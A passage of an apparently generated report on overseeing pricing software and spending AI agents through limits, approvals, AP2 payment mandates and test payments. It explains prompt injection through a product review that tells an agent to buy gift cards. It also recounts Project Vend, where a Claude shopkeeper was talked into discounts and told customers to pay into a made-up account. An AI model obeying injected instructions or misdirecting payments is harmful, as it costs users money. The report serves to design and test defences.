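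Blocking the overrides left many more clothes unsold, and the two-week experiments ended before Zalando would have had to clear them at the end of the season. Some of the extra profit may have disappeared by then, and the managers may have been cutting prices to prevent that.

Zalando's managers chose which prices to examine, whereas in ordinary review by exception the limits determine which prices managers examine. The higher-ranked overrides suggest that people can find prices worth changing among those the software has already passed, which is a good reason to combine limits and approvals.

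### The trial that would compare limits with approvals

None of the pricing studies in this report compares user-set limits with approval of each price. Zalando applied its own limits whether or not it blocked the overrides, and no price needed individual approval. Filippas and colleagues varied how much control owners had but didn't ask anyone to approve prices. The laboratory sellers in Normann and colleagues' study couldn't set limits.

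The closest direct comparison is a study of AI agents, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people supervised a simulated assistant. Those who set rules in advance blocked a smaller share of unrequested actions than those who approved every action, by about 20 percentage points. But they had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions still came back to them for approval. A pricing trial would have to record how people set their limits, because a manager who sets every limit to zero still has to approve each price change.

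A large hotel group could run the trial with three groups of hotels, all using the same software. In one group, managers set a floor, a ceiling and a change limit, and the software sets prices within them. In another, no price changes until a manager approves it. The third group uses review by exception.

Neighbouring hotels compete for the same guests, so every hotel in a town should get the same design to reduce the interference described earlier. Holtz and colleagues found that the direction of the bias from this interference depends on whether a marketplace is short of supply or demand, so the researchers couldn't assume that the estimated effect was too large or too small.

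Each group also needs its own copy of the pricing model, because overrides change the sales data that the software learns from (CRA, *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing*, 2026). If the groups shared a model, decisions by the managers who approve prices would affect recommendations in the other groups.

*Science of price experimentation at Amazon* reports that researchers there sometimes switch products back and forth between two pricing methods, which gives more precise results. This would work poorly for hotels, because guests book weeks ahead and managers carry habits from one design to the next. Keeping each town on one design for at least six months would be better, because the pharmacy managers described earlier took two months just to start overriding prices.

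With 60 towns in each group, and changes in profit that typically vary by 10% between towns, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 5% between the groups. The profit calculation should subtract the cost of the managers' time, or approval will look more profitable than it is.

To measure how well each design catches errors, the researchers could add some deliberately, because large errors are rare in ordinary results and small ones are hard to see. They might cut a few prices by 40% each week and, in half the towns in each group, lower every recommendation by 2% for a month. They would use only cuts so that no guest pays too much. They would record how many of the large errors reached guests and whether anyone noticed the small one. The results would also give the hotel group a measured value for the chance that a reviewer corrects an error, which is the hardest number in the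 decision rule to estimate.

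## Limits and approvals for AI agents that spend or set prices

An AI agent is a model that takes actions for a user, such as ordering groceries or changing a shop's prices. The user can oversee it in the same two ways they would oversee pricing software. They can set a budget, a list of permitted sellers and an expiry date in advance, or require their approval for each purchase.

Suppose a user wants an agent to buy running shoes for less than $100. If the user only sets that price limit, the agent can buy the shoes when the price drops at three in the morning. If the user has to approve the purchase first, they can notice that the shoes are the wrong width, but the sale may be over by the time they wake up.

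### Approving every purchase with OpenAI's Dots

OpenAI requires users to approve each purchase by Dots, its personal agents, which keep working between conversations. Dots pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which requires a security check for every purchase and never shows the agent the user's card details, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves the payment with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. OpenAI launched Wallet in November 2026 for US subscribers to its Pro plan. It extended Wallet to US Plus subscribers on 2 December, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*.

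Approval suits most shoppers better than it suited the managers of the nine hotels, who had about 1,500 prices each. Someone whose agent makes five purchases a week can spend a minute on each. Shoppers also know things the agent may not, such as that they already own a similar jacket.

An approval screen with the items and the total leaves out the options the agent rejected. If the agent picks $140 headphones that another shop sells for $110, the user sees the right product and a correct total, but not the lower price. An agent that regularly overpays like this is as hard to catch as software that sets every rent 2% too low.

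Users can choose what a dot may do by itself and pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy without being asked, but waits for approval before requesting a refund.

A dot may be able to spend money without using Wallet. Ortiz reports that dots can now sign in to websites with saved passwords. A shop may already have the user's card on file, so a user who relies on Wallet's security check should find out whether an order placed that way also needs approval.

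OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time, according to Steele. A user who gets 50 requests a week instead of five will have less patience for each one.

### What people do when an agent keeps asking

The best evidence about frequent approval comes from programming. By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks for the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 93% of the requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*.

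That 93% approval rate is as ambiguous as RealPage's acceptance rates. If 7% of the agent's requests are bad, a perfect reviewer would approve 93%. If 20% are bad, users who approve 93% let through at least 13 bad requests in every 100.

Experienced users turn on full auto-approve, which lets an AI agent act without asking, more often than new users do. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions turned it on about 20% of the time, as Resilient Cyber reports. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Some of this increase may be because people who trust the agent are more likely to reach 750 sessions.

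Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted agent work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, so the agent still usually returned to its user within a minute.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They had partly replaced approval with watching the work and stepping in. This suits programming better than shopping, because a programmer can usually undo a bad change, while a payment to a dishonest seller may be gone by the time the user notices.

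Anthropic offers two ways to reduce approval requests while keeping some protection. One is a sandbox, an isolated space that limits the damage the agent's tools can do. Anthropic describes it as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability. The other is auto mode, which reviews actions automatically. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, prefers auto mode to constant approval but points out that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of cases.

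### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, supports both limits and approval. The first version focused on purchases with the user present, according to AP2's published roadmap. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, also covers purchases the agent makes while the user is away.

The user gives permission through a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the agent may do. A closed mandate covers one particular purchase, while an open mandate covers any purchase that meets its conditions. Each purchase needs a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money.

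AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. With the user away, the purchase works like this:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of the sneakers, in one size, from one shop. The payment mandate allows up to $200 to that shop. Both expire after an hour.
2. A wallet app or similar program shows the user these terms, confirms the user's identity and signs the mandates. AP2 calls this program the trusted surface, and it can't rely on a language model. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
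3. The user leaves. The agent fills a basket, and the shop returns a signed checkout with a price of $199.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for this basket. They contain a hash, a short code calculated from the shop's checkout. If anyone changes the basket, the code no longer matches.
5. The company that holds the user's card details checks the payment against the user's limits and releases a payment token.
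6. The shop checks the basket against the user's limits. Its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this purchase and takes the money.
7. The shop and the processor send back signed receipts.

If the user is present, the agent fills the basket. The user then sees the sneakers and the $199 price, and approves the closed mandates directly. The shop receives a closed mandate either way, but if the user is away, it also has to check that mandate against the open one.

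If the shop can't tell whether a basket meets the user's conditions, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase, which is a form of review by exception. A basket that clearly breaks a limit fails.

The mandates and receipts also record what the user allowed, what the agent chose and what the shop charged. An auditor of pricing software would often have to collect the equivalent figures just for the audit.

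AP2 has had little practical use so far. In April 2026, Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in. In late July, Lumar, a company that analyses websites, described it as in early pilots, with no verified use in production by outside companies.

### How a $100 limit allows $2,000 of spending

AP2's *Payment Mandate* has separate settings for the amount of each payment, the number of payments and the total budget. Suppose a user asks an agent to keep an office kitchen stocked and signs a mandate for up to $100 per purchase, reusable up to 20 times. The agent can spend $2,000 in total without exceeding the $100 limit.

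The most it can spend is the smaller of two amounts:

maximum spending = min(total budget, limit per purchase × number of purchases)

The table shows the result for a mandate that lasts 30 days.

| Limits the user signs | Most the agent can spend |
|---|---|
| $100 per purchase, no reuse | $100 |
| $100 per purchase, once a week | $500 |
| $100 per purchase, up to 20 times on demand | $2,000 |
| $100 per purchase, any number of times on demand | No maximum |
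| $100 per purchase, up to 20 times on demand, $300 total budget | $300 |

A total budget limits how much an agent can spend across all its purchases, just as a price ceiling limits how far repeated increases can raise a price when pricing software otherwise limits only the size of each change.

Separate budgets for each seller can add up in the same way. If an agent can pay each of five sellers up to $300 a month, it can spend $1,500 in total. Adding a sixth seller raises the total to $1,800, even though nobody has changed an amount. Dakota, whose payment software uses per-seller budgets, requires an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments before a user can add a seller. Replacing a seller counts as adding one, because the new seller's budget is unspent.

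Budgets also add up across mandates. A user who signs five mandates with a $300 budget each has allowed $1,500 of spending, and may have forgotten some of them. AP2's designers recommend that each mandate last only as long as the agent needs to finish its task, and that agents show users a list of their active mandates.

### Where the comparison with pricing breaks down

Prices lie on a single scale, so a minimum and a maximum can rule out every price the user doesn't want. A landlord who sets a floor of $1,950 and a ceiling of $2,400 knows every rent the software could charge for the apartment. A shopper who sets a $200 spending limit knows much less about what the agent could do, because it could go to any seller and buy shoes, gift cards or a subscription that renews every month.

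Limits matter most when an agent is under attack. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions for the agent in something it reads, such as a product review that tells it to buy gift cards from the attacker's shop. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent this, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. The limits are meant to contain the damage.

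| Limits in the mandate | Worst the agent could do |
|---|---|
| Up to $200 | Pay the attacker $200 |
| Up to $200, one trusted shop | Buy $200 of the wrong goods from that shop |
| Up to $200, one trusted shop, one pair of the chosen shoes | Buy the right shoes at a bad price |

Each added limit makes the agent safer but less useful. An agent that may buy only one product from one shop has little left to decide except when to buy.

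Other wishes are hard to turn into a limit. One example in AP2's documentation is a request to buy two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price and the number of tickets are easy to check. Version 0.2 has no standard limit for closeness to the stage, so someone would have to list every acceptable seat in advance or ask the user to confirm the seats.

Developers can define new kinds of limit, and a company that doesn't recognise one has to treat it as failed. This is safer than ignoring the limit. For example, if a limit ruled out seats at the back, ignoring it would let the agent buy them.

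A user can also give the agent an instruction such as "prefer good value to famous brands". This works like a strategy parameter in pricing software. It affects every choice the agent makes, but the user can't predict any particular purchase from it, and no shop can check it.

None of these limits covers the information the agent gives away. An agent that buys medicine for $20 from a permitted pharmacy could stay within its budget and still tell the pharmacy far more about the user's health than the pharmacy needs to know. AP2 keeps card details away from the agent and shows a company only the limits it needs to check, but it doesn't control what the agent writes to a seller.

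The limits can be sensitive, as they are for competing landlords. A payment processor has to see the $200 maximum to check the payment, and under AP2 a shop can be its own processor. The shop has already set the $199 price by then, but if the mandate allows repeat purchases, the shop knows it could charge $200 next time.

The comparison works much better for amounts, dates and numbers of purchases, because a user can calculate the worst case for each in advance, much as a landlord can calculate how far a rent could rise in four weeks.

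### Project Vend, an agent that set prices

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, the workplace chat service. Anthropic described the results in *Project Vend* (2025).

The shop lost money. Staff talked the model into giving them discount codes, and it gave some goods away. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

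A price floor would have prevented some of this if the checkout had applied it after any discount. Airbnb doesn't apply its hosts' minimum prices that way.

But a price floor can't make the model accept a good offer. It also can't catch payments to a made-up account, because the price may be correct. Stopping those payments requires a separate rule about where customers' money can go.

In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the shop had newer models and better tools, and it mostly stopped losing money. It also had a second agent, acting as chief executive, that reviewed the first agent's requests to treat customers leniently. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive still approved about 89% of these requests, close to the share of requests that Claude Code's users approve.

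The chief executive also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave away revenue. A limit on discounts would not have covered these, so anyone who sets one also has to look for other ways of losing money. Similarly, a landlord's override did not cover the premiums that RealPage's software added afterwards.

Anthropic suspected that the shop had made money despite its chief executive. It gave more credit to a simple procedure that had the shop's agent look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This gave the agent better information for each decision instead of adding an approval afterward.

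The trials were small, and some customers enjoyed trying to trick the shop. The models were also much weaker than today's. Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures between the two phases, so the results don't show the separate effect of each change.

### Who writes the limits

In AP2, the agent drafts the mandate and the user signs it. If the user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent drafts a mandate for $1,000, the mistake is visible on the screen, but the user has to read the mandate to catch it. A user who signs without reading has approved every purchase the mandate allows. It would be safer for the user to type the maximum amount and let the agent fill in the rest.

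Limits written in advance can also turn back into approvals, as most of the rules in Yan's study did.

In a workplace, the person who sets an AI agent's approval rules may not be the one who relies on them. OpenAI's workspace agents, which companies build for their staff, need approval by default for actions that change something. The agent's author can alter this setting, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, so an employee who uses a colleague's agent should check whether the approval step is still there.

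### Whether anything outside the model enforces them

A user could tell the agent not to spend more than $100, but this depends on the model following the instruction, and a prompt injection may stop it from doing so. A limit is more dependable when ordinary software checks it and the agent can't change that software. AP2 requires this for every check of a mandate. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry group of AI developers, likewise suggests that businesses deploying agents use fixed controls in the surrounding systems, such as sandboxes.

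AP2's protection is weaker against an agent that uses the same open mandate twice. The agent's provider is mainly responsible for preventing this. The card company and the payment processor may reject a duplicate but don't have to. The designers suggest that ordinary software should check each closed mandate before signing it with the agent's key. If a provider lets the model sign directly, the protection depends on a model that the protocol treats as a potential attacker.

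A total budget is also harder to enforce than a limit on each purchase, because someone has to keep a running total. Farigate, which makes software that checks agents' payments, records AP2's budget and reuse limits but doesn't yet enforce them. In the office kitchen example, its software would record the $300 budget and still let the fourth $100 purchase through. Another company in the chain might stop that purchase, but only if it keeps its own total.

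Outside AP2, a bank can't check most of these limits because it doesn't know about them. It sees a $100 charge from a supermarket, but not that the user allowed only coffee. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for the companies involved in a payment to see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

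Even when the right company enforces a limit, the limit can be wrong because of a mistake about units. AP2 defines the maximum for each payment in cents, so the 20000 in its sneaker example means $200. But another example gives a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. If one company writes 20000 to mean cents and another reads it as dollars, the agent could spend up to $20,000.

### Testing an agent's limits

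The user's company or the vendor can find such mistakes by sending test payments that should fail. For example, if a mandate allows coffee from one seller, up to $100 per purchase and $300 in total, until Friday, each test payment could break one of those limits.

| Test payment | Correct result |
|---|---|
| $100.01 | Rejected |
| $1 to a different seller | Rejected |
| $50 on Saturday | Rejected |
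| $60 after the agent has spent $250 | Rejected |
| Two payments of $100 at the same moment, after the agent has spent $200 | Only one goes through |
| $50 of gift cards from the permitted seller | Rejected, or sent to the user |

The fifth test catches a fault that the others miss. If the software checks both payments before it records either, each appears to bring the total to exactly $300, but the agent spends $400.

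The tester should send these payments straight to the software that checks them. Asking the agent to overspend is a weaker test. If the agent refuses, it followed its instructions that time, but the tester still doesn't know whether anything would have stopped the payment.

A company should also test whether its reviewer catches mistakes. It could add a few wrong orders to the list, such as ten boxes of coffee instead of one, and cancel any that the reviewer approves before the seller ships them. If the reviewer catches nine out of ten in the first week but only four out of ten in the third, the company should cut the number of requests or use limits for some of the checks.

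An update can give an agent a new way to pay, so the company should repeat the tests after each one. For example, once Dots could sign in to websites with saved passwords, a user who had tested only Wallet would have needed to test those websites too.
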